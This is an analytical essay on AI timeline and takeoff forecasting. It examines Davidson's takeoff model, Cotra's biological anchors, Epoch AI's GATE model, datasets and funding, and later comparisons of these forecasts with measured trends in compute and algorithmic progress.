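The human-brain estimate shows how rough some of this reasoning is. Davidson judged from a few studies that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive 10% increases, or roughly 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. He assumed that a model ten times larger needs a hundred times more training compute, which gives a gap of two orders of magnitude. He also raised the serious objection that AI is far better at some tasks than at others, just as calculators outperform people at arithmetic but can't do other work that people find easy.

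The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, so with a requirement of 1e36 FLOP the gap could not exceed 12 orders of magnitude. The gap could also be small, because organisations may find it hard to hand over part of a job, in which case AI would do little paid work until it could do nearly all of it. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he would not have been surprised by one or eight.

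He also changed the gap according to the compute requirement, so Cotra's number enters his model twice. The table uses the middle of his ranges and assumes that effective compute keeps growing at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Cotra forecast for the period when budgets are still rising quickly.

| Compute requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Compute to automate 20% of tasks (FLOP) | Years to cross the gap |
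|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 2.5 | 3e27 | 7 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 1e32 | 11 |
| 1e38 | 5.5 | 3e32 | 15 |

Once budgets reach Cotra's ceiling, growth slows to about 0.26 orders of magnitude a year and the middle row takes about 15 years, so her trends imply a takeoff of a decade or more. Davidson got a much shorter takeoff because he changed those trends.

### More money

Davidson expected governments and large companies to "wake up" before AGI to how much money advanced AI could make. When he wrote, he put the AI chip market at only about $20 billion a year. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work would be worth trillions, and he thought investors would react well before it existed.

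After that, he guessed, the world's chip output would grow by about 22% a year. He based this figure on an average of evidence from the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He also expected the share of the world's chips that developers use for their largest training run to grow 75% a year until it reached about 10%. If AI reached the 20% mark after 2030, he thought, this share would have room to grow 10- to 100-fold.

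These are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 100% multiplies a quantity by about 2.7 in a year. They are useful because the growth rates of quantities that multiply together can be added. If chip prices keep improving at their recent rate of 25% a year and algorithms at 31%, effective compute at first grows by 153% a year. The rate drops to 78% when the share of the world's chips can rise no further. If that share can grow by 1.5 orders of magnitude, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute takes about seven years.

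Davidson argued that if AI becomes very capable while the largest training run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips, one company could buy most of a year's supply and make a run a hundred times larger than any before it. There would be less room for such a jump if developers had already scaled up their training. He did not recommend that they do so, because larger runs might also alert investors to AI's potential earlier and leave fewer years to prepare.

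### AI that speeds up its own development

Davidson's other change was to add a feedback loop, absent from Cotra's model, in which AI contributes to the research that improves it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces his model to Cotra's framework and to earlier economic models of automation, such as one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. From the economic models he took the idea that research and production consist of many tasks, which machines gradually take over.

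His simplest versions of the equations are:

Software research = L^(1 − f) × C^f

Hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

World output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

In each line, L is the number of people at work in that sector, K is its physical equipment, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers there, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. C drops out when f is zero, because people perform all the cognitive tasks, and L drops out when f is one.

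Davidson's model also assumes that each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Davidson fitted r to past data and got 5.2 for FLOP per dollar. For algorithms, the data suggested 2.5, but he used 1.25.

One pass through the software loop, using roughly Davidson's figures, shows how it accelerates. In this example, AI does 20% of the tasks, human effort grows by 25% a year, and effective compute grows by 100% a year.

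1. Research effort grows by 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100%, or 40% a year.
2. Algorithms improve by 1.25 × 40%, or 50% a year. With people alone the figure would be 31%.
3. Effective compute now grows by 119% a year, because the faster progress in algorithms adds 19 points.
4. After a year, the largest training run is about half an order of magnitude bigger. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 10% more of them, and f is 30%.
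5. On the next pass, research effort grows by 53% a year and algorithms improve by about 67%.

This example exaggerates the early speed-up because progress depends on all the research ever done, and that total takes time to respond when yearly effort jumps. Davidson thought the delay could be more than ten years for chips. On the other hand, the example leaves out two other feedback loops. Better chips also make AI researchers cheaper to run, and a richer economy buys more chips.

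He calculated that AI would add more to research growth than extra people and money once it did about 25% of the tasks, or perhaps 35% allowing for bottlenecks. The figure for spending on chips was 45%. In the version without bottlenecks, AI alone would add 30% a year to world output once it did 60% of the tasks.

Because the loops interact, Davidson found no simple formula for the length of takeoff and relied on simulation. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and put a version online where visitors can enter their own numbers, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

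### A decade earlier

Davidson's best guess for takeoff was about three years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043 in Davidson's because of self-improvement. Faster spending must also account for some of the shift, since Davidson changed both assumptions. His date was earlier even though his compute requirement was ten times higher than Cotra's, which would have added about three or four years at her growth rates.

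The model also implies that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner if the compute requirement stays fixed, which many readers found odd. With a wide gap, AI starts doing useful work long before it can do everything, and that work speeds up the remaining development, whereas with a narrow gap AI contributes little until the end.

Someone who planned around 2053 and a gradual takeoff could expect many years of useful warning. Under Davidson's model, they would have ten years less, and only about three years between the first large economic effects and full automation. For people in AI safety who had relied on the 2020 report, this was probably a bigger practical change than most criticisms of its anchors, even though Davidson's model accepted those anchors.

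Davidson did not expect world output to track AI closely, because in his model physical equipment limits production. He warned that dangerous abilities might appear long before any effect was visible in economic figures. AI would probably need to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks to take over, he thought. He acknowledged that his calculation is less useful to someone who thinks a much narrower system, such as one that excels only at hacking, could cause a catastrophe.

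### GATE and the choice of investment

Epoch AI later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which has three linked parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated work, and the third turns automated work into output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

In the model's middle part, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the compute available to train it and to run it. Epoch AI describes this approach as inspired by Moravec and by Cotra's 2020 report. As in Davidson's model, AI can do every task once training reaches a certain level. Users can set that level, along with the returns to research, the limits of hardware and how far human and AI work depend on each other.

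GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment grows. Davidson chose growth rates by judgement and applied them after the wake-up. In GATE, an imaginary planner decides each year how much society should consume, invest in AI and invest in everything else, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

| | 2020 report | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | Median of 1e35 FLOP, for transformative AI | Median of 1e36 FLOP, for AGI | Set by the user |
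| AI that does part of the work | Left out | Begins to matter at 20% of tasks | Share rises with compute |
| Growth of investment | Fixed schedule with a ceiling | Much faster after investors wake up | Chosen by the planner |
| Effect of AI on its own progress | None | Faster research and a richer economy | More output to invest in chips and research |

In the basic version of the model, the planner knows in advance what compute will achieve. A planner who knows that full automation needs 1e33 FLOP has more reason to build chips now than one who knows that it needs 1e36. A lower requirement should therefore reduce the amount of compute still needed and also make compute grow faster, whereas in Cotra's model it only reduces the amount still needed.

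Real investors do not know how much compute automation will require, so Epoch AI included an optional setting in which the planner starts with beliefs about how compute translates into automation and revises them as results come in. Epoch AI expected this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Another option accounts for companies that spend too little on research because competitors share the benefits.

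GATE is more a tool for exploring assumptions than a forecast. It is good evidence that Cotra's way of relating compute to automation had entered economic modelling by 2025, but much weaker evidence that economists accepted her compute estimate, since users can replace it.

### What holds without a compute requirement

Some of Davidson's results do not depend on Cotra's estimate. The main one is his condition for what he called a software singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

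Suppose that 1,000 AI systems take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done, and that algorithms double in efficiency r times as a result. If r is exactly one, the same chips can then run 2,000 AI systems. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but twice as many systems are doing it, so it also takes a year. If r is above one, the chips can run more than 2,000 systems, and the second doubling is quicker than the first. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

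This argument does not use a compute requirement, and neither does the 2025 analysis of a software intelligence explosion by Forethought, a research organisation. Someone who rejects every biological anchor can still accept the reasoning and argue about the value of r.

Davidson's choice of r was less independent. He divided the 52% yearly gain in image-recognition efficiency by the 20% yearly growth in research on it to get 2.5, then halved that to match Cotra's discount on algorithmic progress. Both values are above one, but 1.25 is close enough to that threshold that a modest error would reverse the conclusion. He tested values from 0.8 to 5 and expected r to fall as algorithms approached their physical limits.

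A higher training requirement delays AGI but makes the period just after it more abrupt, because the chips used to train the AGI can then run more copies of it. Davidson worked through a case in which training takes 1e32 FLOP over four months, after which a tenth of the same chips run 100 million AI researchers at 1e16 FLOP per second each. He estimated that doubling the efficiency of algorithms by then would take about four million researcher-years, which these researchers would complete in about a month or less. If training took 1e36 FLOP and each researcher still ran at 1e16 FLOP per second, there would be 10,000 times as many researchers.

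This estimate leaves out the time that experiments take. Adding researchers cannot make the work go 10,000 times faster if they have to wait for chips to finish a test, and Davidson noted that his simulation did not include such delays.

### One number in many models

Later modellers who start from the median of Cotra's very wide distribution tend to produce forecasts that agree with hers and with one another. Most of this agreement comes from their shared input, though readers may mistake it for confirmation.

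If the true requirement is 1e33 rather than 1e36, a forecast that uses the higher number is about eight years too late at Cotra's pace and about four and a half years too late at the faster pace Davidson expected just after the wake-up. The error delays Davidson's forecast less because each order of magnitude takes less time at his pace. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't correct the error, because both are too late.

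Davidson, for example, halved r, a parameter for algorithmic progress in his model, to match Cotra's estimate. He calculated that AGI would come about three years sooner without this change. His 2043 forecast for AGI was therefore not independent evidence about the pace of algorithmic progress. Later data indicated that algorithms had improved much faster than either of them assumed, and a 2025 rerun of his model with updated trends gives 2030.

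The modellers also knew one another. Epoch AI coded Davidson's model before it built GATE. Davidson thanked Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Christiano for comments. He also thanked Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn, who had criticised the 2020 report.

Davidson called his estimates of investment and research "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He used wide ranges in his simulations, and the online version lets a sceptic enter a different compute requirement. In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he set out conclusions he thought would stand "even if you don't buy the compute-centric framework".

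These answer the charge of false precision well. They do less to address the copying of estimates, because moving a slider shows a user what follows from another number without showing which number is right. The length of takeoff has somewhat better support than the date, because Davidson based the gap partly on evidence that Cotra had not used for this purpose, such as how quickly Go programs improve with training. He relied on her for the compute requirement itself.

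### Bottlenecks outside compute

Critics also complained that a compute-driven model leaves out other factors that could hold AI back. Davidson's simple equations are open to this objection because they let plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another.

If AI does half the tasks in an industry and its compute increases a hundredfold while the number of people stays the same, output rises tenfold in the simple version of the model. Davidson used a version in which tasks depend more strongly on one another. With moderate dependence (−0.5 on the scale economists use, where zero gives the simple version), the same increase in compute raises output by a factor of only 3.3. Even unlimited compute would raise it no more than fourfold, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. He applied the same reasoning to physical equipment, and expected that unlimited thinking by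 AI would only about quadruple world output until people built more equipment or invented better technology.

This answers the objection for labour and equipment. Other gaps remain:

- **Data.** Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes the supply of training data. One defender of Davidson's model accepted this, and said that a shortage would make AGI arrive later and might slow takeoff.
- **Regulation and habit.** Davidson did not model the time between AI being able to do a job and somebody letting it. He expected such delays to be long in much of the economy but short in AI research and chip manufacturing, which are the industries that drive his loops.
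- **New kinds of work.** GATE has a fixed list of tasks. In reality people may move into jobs that do not exist yet, and AI would have to learn those too. Davidson argued that his fuller version covers part of this, because the tasks that AI cannot do become more important as it takes over the others.
- **One measure of progress.** Both models treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that an improvement may help large training runs much more than small ones, or the reverse.

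Most of these omissions make the forecasts too early or the takeoff too fast. One reader who studied Davidson's report at length came up with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged the reader to publish them. Davidson thought his model also erred in the other direction. It leaves out AI's contribution to research in fields other than chips and software, and it assumes that AI does nothing special to speed up the building of chip factories. He also worried that the model was too cautious about hardware research spending, which grows steadily after the wake-up, whereas investors might increase it severalfold at once.

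## Datasets built to measure the model's inputs

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, which Davidson also relied on, came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012, and found that the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The measurement was careful, but it covered one task at one fairly low level of accuracy, and Cotra had to extend it to systems that could do a scientist's job.

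Data on growth in training compute were also limited. The usual reference in 2020 was OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which covered 15 systems. Most of the measurements forecasters now use come from Epoch AI, which seven researchers launched in 2022.

### How Epoch AI began, and who paid

In its founding statement, Epoch AI set out to "clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", using Cotra's term "transformative AI" and her definition of it. It planned to build forecasting models and to set their parameters from data it collected on trends in machine learning. Its first publications included explainers of two existing models, one from the 2020 report and one from Davidson's work on semi-informative priors. Davidson was an adviser to Epoch, and Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, reviewed Cotra's draft.

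Another founder, Anson Ho, wrote Epoch AI's explainer of the 2020 report. He suspected that few people had read all 200-odd pages of the report, but he had heard of people using its results in AI governance and thought it had probably strongly influenced the views of many AI safety researchers.

All this is good evidence that the 2020 report influenced what Epoch AI chose to study, but it doesn't show that the report prompted anyone to start collecting data. Jaime Sevilla, later Epoch AI's director, and his colleagues had published a study of model sizes in June 2021. Their first large paper on training compute extended OpenAI's 2018 study, and its main text does not discuss the 2020 report. The Epoch AI website now lists 2021 as the founding year.

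The link through funding is clearer. Open Philanthropy was already paying for Sevilla's work before the launch. In June 2022 it gave the new organisation $1.96 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes the recipient as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI. These are the main grants since then:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
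|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support, over two years |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The dates come from Epoch AI, though Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) places the $4.1 million grant in February 2025. Two smaller grants bring the total to about $47.8 million. The other donations whose amounts Epoch AI lists add up to about $2.2 million, so one foundation has supplied about 95% of the listed money.

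Open Philanthropy therefore funded both the forecast and most of the data people use to check it. Several of Epoch AI's measurements differ from Cotra's assumptions, even though this funding could have made Epoch AI reluctant to contradict the report.

### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers selected those by judgement.

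Developers often don't publish the FLOP used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the chip time used. Epoch AI's documentation gives both calculations for Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 language model. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word on average). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4e23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million hours of chip time. The chips can do 312 trillion operations a second, and at 40% of that speed they would have done 7.7e23 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within 10%.

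Sevilla and his colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line. A slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year means a doubling every six months. They repeated the fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data. Each time, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, because their two estimation methods could differ by about that much.

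Training compute doubled roughly every 21 months until 2010 and every six months afterwards. OpenAI's 2018 study had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. The new paper also described a separate group of much larger models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. The researchers picked these models by eye and then set a numerical cutoff to match, and they said they were not confident that the group was distinct.

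In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It found that compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, close to its 2022 figure of fourfold. For the two years since the first paper, it estimated 4.4-fold annual growth, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8 because two years is too short to measure the growth rate precisely.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI found nearly the same growth rate whether it tracked the top five, ten or fifteen models.

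Developers have reached these totals by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and that at current rates developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to keep the trend going.

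Epoch AI's database has grown to 3,731 models, but only 38% of them have a figure for training compute. Epoch labels each entry by precision and expects "confident" entries to be right within a factor of three, "likely" ones within ten and "speculative" ones within thirty.

Training compute estimates for many of the largest models are among the least certain, because developers say little about these models. Epoch AI estimated 3.4e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1e26, based on Anthropic's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It had even less information about Claude Opus 4. It estimated 1.5e26 FLOP, reasoning that this larger model had almost certainly used more compute than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure was also an estimate, and could be comparable to rival models of its generation.

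Random errors of this size don't affect the trend much. Six years of fivefold growth is a factor of more than 10,000, and a threefold error in either direction on a single model is small by comparison. An error shared by recent estimates would matter more. If older figures were right but every current one were ten times too low, the real growth rate would be about sevenfold a year. Estimates like the one for Claude Opus 4 also rest on the assumption that bigger, newer models use more compute, so they can't be independent evidence that compute is still growing.

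The assumption that training runs will keep growing may be wrong. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Epoch's database counts only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once earlier experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Cotra's model also concerns the cost of a single final run, so the database measures the relevant quantity, but a developer's total compute can grow while its final runs shrink.

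### Chip prices and training costs

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, another Epoch AI founder, checked this in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). Most AI developers train on graphics processors, so they divided speed by price for 470 of these chips released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across all the chips, and in just over two years for those that AI researchers used.

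The current series instead tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, after inflation, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. On this measure, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. But it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. One such jump in three years is weak evidence for a yearly rate, and the figure will depend on when the generation after Blackwell arrives.

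Costs follow from compute and prices. Epoch AI converts one into the other with a formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second takes 112 million chip-hours, which costs about $225 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI allows for 15% to 35% utilisation in ordinary training, which puts the cost between $160 million and $375 million. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, it assumes 5% to 20%. At 5%, the same run would cost over $1 billion. The cost is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more even when the FLOP count is exact.

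*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) built on estimates that Epoch AI had made with the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The researchers estimated the cost of up to 45 models in three ways. The first spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added electricity, the second used cloud rental prices, and the third included staff and experiments. By the first method, the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), according to Epoch AI's summary. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is 3.5-fold a year.

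### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress had the largest data gap in 2020, and its measurements are still the weakest. Researchers can't measure it directly from chip specifications or spending records, so they infer it by comparing the compute that models from different years need to reach the same performance.

Ege Erdil and Besiroglu returned to image classification in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). Hernandez and Brown had measured the compute needed to reach one fixed accuracy, while Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to many published results, with accuracy depending on compute, the amount of training data and the year. In this model, progress over time has the same effect as multiplying everyone's compute by a growing factor, and the fit estimates how fast that factor grows. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with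 a 95% interval of four to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and Erdil, with other colleagues, did the same for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. This was the first large measurement of algorithmic progress on the kind of model developers were by then trying to scale up.

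Differences within the interval compound over a long forecast. Over ten years, a halving every eight months cuts the compute requirement about 33,000-fold. A halving every 14 months cuts it 380-fold, and one every five months cuts it 17 million-fold. The two ends differ by more than four and a half orders of magnitude, which is wider than the gap between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate also has a wide range.

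Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because compute has grown while algorithms have improved, which leaves a regression with little data to separate the two effects. The benchmark results are also noisy, and they measure how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They leave out later gains from training it to follow instructions or reason through problems, the source of many recent improvements.

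Sevilla gave a more concrete case in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). Another researcher had trained a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $700, and guessed that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019, a 140-fold fall in five years. If chips became four times cheaper to use over that period, as a halving every two and a half years implies, software and everything else account for the remaining fall of about 36-fold, or a halving roughly every year. This is within the range of the measured trends, but it is a rough check because the original cost is a guess and copying a known result is easier than producing it for the first time.

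### Training data

Cotra's model has no term for data, though she had named a shortage of it as a possible cause of delay.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated how much public text people have written, mostly from the size of the indexed web, and adjusted the total for quality and for developers' ability to use the same text more than once. It then compared this stock with the growth of training sets. The 2022 version projected that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. The revision took account of evidence that developers could filter ordinary web pages into good training material. It estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and projected that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032.

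Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, less than 1% of that stock. A developer who doubled its training set every year would reach about 300 trillion in 2030. The estimate is less useful for predicting when progress will stop, because developers can also train on images, text written by other models, and practice at tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much useful material these sources can supply.

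### A bound without the brain

All of these series measure what developers can afford. Even perfect data on chips, budgets and algorithms would leave the compute requirement unknown, which is the part of the model that Cotra took from biology.

*The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu at Epoch AI, proposes an alternative based on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute increases. Some of that error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing.

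When an ideal judge tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote a text, each token of the model's text gives the judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's avoidable error. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) divided by that error, in tokens, and so has to read more as the error shrinks. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that once the model can write something as long as a scientific paper that the judge can't tell from a person's writing, it can do the work that went into such papers. Because real readers are worse than ideal judges, Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for a reader who needs more text to decide.

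The next table applies this to a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The last column assumes a reader who needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable error per token | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a slower reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 0.16 | 15 | 150 |
| 1e30 | 0.027 | 87 | 870 |
| 1e35 | 0.0045 | 510 | 5,100 |
| 1e40 | 0.00077 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

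A text ten times longer takes about six and a half orders of magnitude more compute. If a short paper is around 5,000 tokens long, the requirement is about 1e35 FLOP, which is also Davidson's figure for Cotra's median. But the requirement depends on the reader, and it drops to about 3e30 FLOP for one who is 50 times slower than an ideal judge.

The result is an upper bound because a model could transform the economy without passing for a person. For example, a program that writes correct proofs in an inhuman style is still useful. In this respect, the direct approach is closer to Karnofsky's reading of the 2020 report as a soft upper limit on the date than to Cotra's own central estimate.

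It avoids the hardest objection to the anchors because it doesn't assume that brains and chips use computation alike. But it has two serious problems. The first is that the scaling law has to hold for about ten orders of magnitude beyond the models that DeepMind's researchers tested, which is the kind of assumption Yudkowsky had disputed. The second is that, under the same law, the best use of 1e35 FLOP is to train on about 4e18 tokens, more than 10,000 times the stock that Villalobos and his colleagues estimated. A developer could not scale that far with human text alone, and text from other sources may not follow the same law.

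### Uses beyond timelines

By 2022, Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD were already using the founders' compute data, though all three had readers with no particular interest in transformative AI. The audience is now much broader. Epoch AI has advised clients including the EU's AI Office and the British government's technology department, and it worked with the Electric Power Research Institute on a study of the energy that AI training needs. Investment firms also pay for its research. Regulators use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Epoch AI says it does not lobby or recommend policies, though it may estimate how many developers a proposed threshold would affect.

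The data now cover much more than the four inputs of the 2020 report. Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite images and building permits, and counts chip sales. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it began estimating how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. It also publishes polls on how people use AI, test scores for new models and figures on software vulnerabilities, none of which Cotra's model needs.

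## The report's assumptions checked against measured trends

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data, which by then covered the first five years of Cotra's forecast. In 2026 Alexander used Crox's numbers on Astral Codex Ten to explain why the 2020 report got so much right but still produced a date that looked twenty years too late. He blamed one input, algorithmic progress.

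### The inputs, one at a time

The table gives each trend as a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means 40% growth per year. Cotra expected budgets to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so her forecast has two columns.

| Input | 2020 report, 2019 to 2025 | 2020 report, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Length of the run (already part of its cost) | no separate figure | no separate figure | 1.4 |
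| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Training compute | 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 5 to 6 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 10.7 to 15 |

The measured figures come from Epoch AI, mostly via Crox and Alexander. The figure for training compute is a range because multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives about 3.6, while counting the FLOP of actual models gives 4 to 5. The first column goes from AlphaStar, at about $1 million and 1e23 FLOP, to the $1 billion training run that Cotra expected in 2025.

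Cotra's assumptions were most accurate for physical compute. They imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that year, used about 5e26. At ordinary rental prices, that run would cost a little over $1 billion. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalled thinking in 2020 that Cotra had confused venture capital with the debt markets, which would never lend on such a scale, but admitted that she had been right.

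Alexander lists the length of training runs as something Cotra ignored. That is a little unfair, because her budget covers the whole run, and a longer run costs more. But her spending forecast has been too low since 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is that costs are still growing 3.5-fold a year, while she forecast 1.4-fold growth.

The report's biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's rates imply that a developer in 2025 would need between a third and a sixth of the compute needed for the same result in 2020. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer needs only about 1/243 as much.

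### Closing twelve orders of magnitude

The 2020 report's median compute requirement was about 1e35 FLOP, roughly a trillion times the 1e23 FLOP used in the largest training run of 2019. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which training compute grows each year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Whose figure | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
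|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Crox, for Davidson's original model | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | Alexander, for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | Alexander, measured | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 | Crox, measured | 1.08 | 11 | 2031 |

The 3.6 is probably a slip, since Alexander had just given it as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Growth of 3.6 would also have closed the gap a decade before Cotra's median, whereas 2.5 gives almost exactly her date. If the modellers assumed 2.5, effective compute grew four to five times as fast as they expected, and Alexander's comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 understates their error.

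The last two dates hold only if growth continues at the same rate. Physical compute that grows 3.6-fold a year from 1e23 FLOP reaches about 3e29 by 2032, and Crox thought energy supply could start to block training runs at around 1e29. He put the limits from chip production and data at about 1e30. If growth fell back to 2.5-fold a year in 2030, the gap would close around 2034.

### How Crox got to 2030

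Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox did more than put in those numbers. He made two separate changes to a version of the model in which AI could automate the whole economy around 2040.

He first raised the growth rates. To make algorithms improve threefold a year, he kept Davidson's returns to research at 1.25 and assumed research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. These faster trends moved the date to late 2034.

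He then cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000, from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and he estimated that their training used about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. On Davidson's curve, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes six orders of magnitude more compute, so a little over five remained. This change alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028.

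Crox doubted that companies could keep raising their spending at the same pace, so he did not settle on 2028. He worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet, two of them with growth slowing from 2025. One scenario gave 2026, another 2027 or 2028, and the third 2035. He reported a mean of 2030.

Faster trends account for only about half of the shift. The rest comes from a lower requirement, the quantity Cotra took from biology, which nobody has measured. Crox cited a METR test on which late-2024 systems scored about as well as researchers given four hours, and interviews in which AI researchers described what they could already hand over to AI. He admitted that 2.5% was hard to ground in data. In his slowest scenario, he assumed 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which put the requirement at 1e35, the same as Cotra's median.

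His spreadsheet also compares the cost of single training runs with company budgets, a flaw he conceded when a reader raised it. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, while OpenAI's total compute bill for 2024 was around $7 billion. A developer that can afford the final training run may still be unable to afford the other compute it needs.

### One wrong number?

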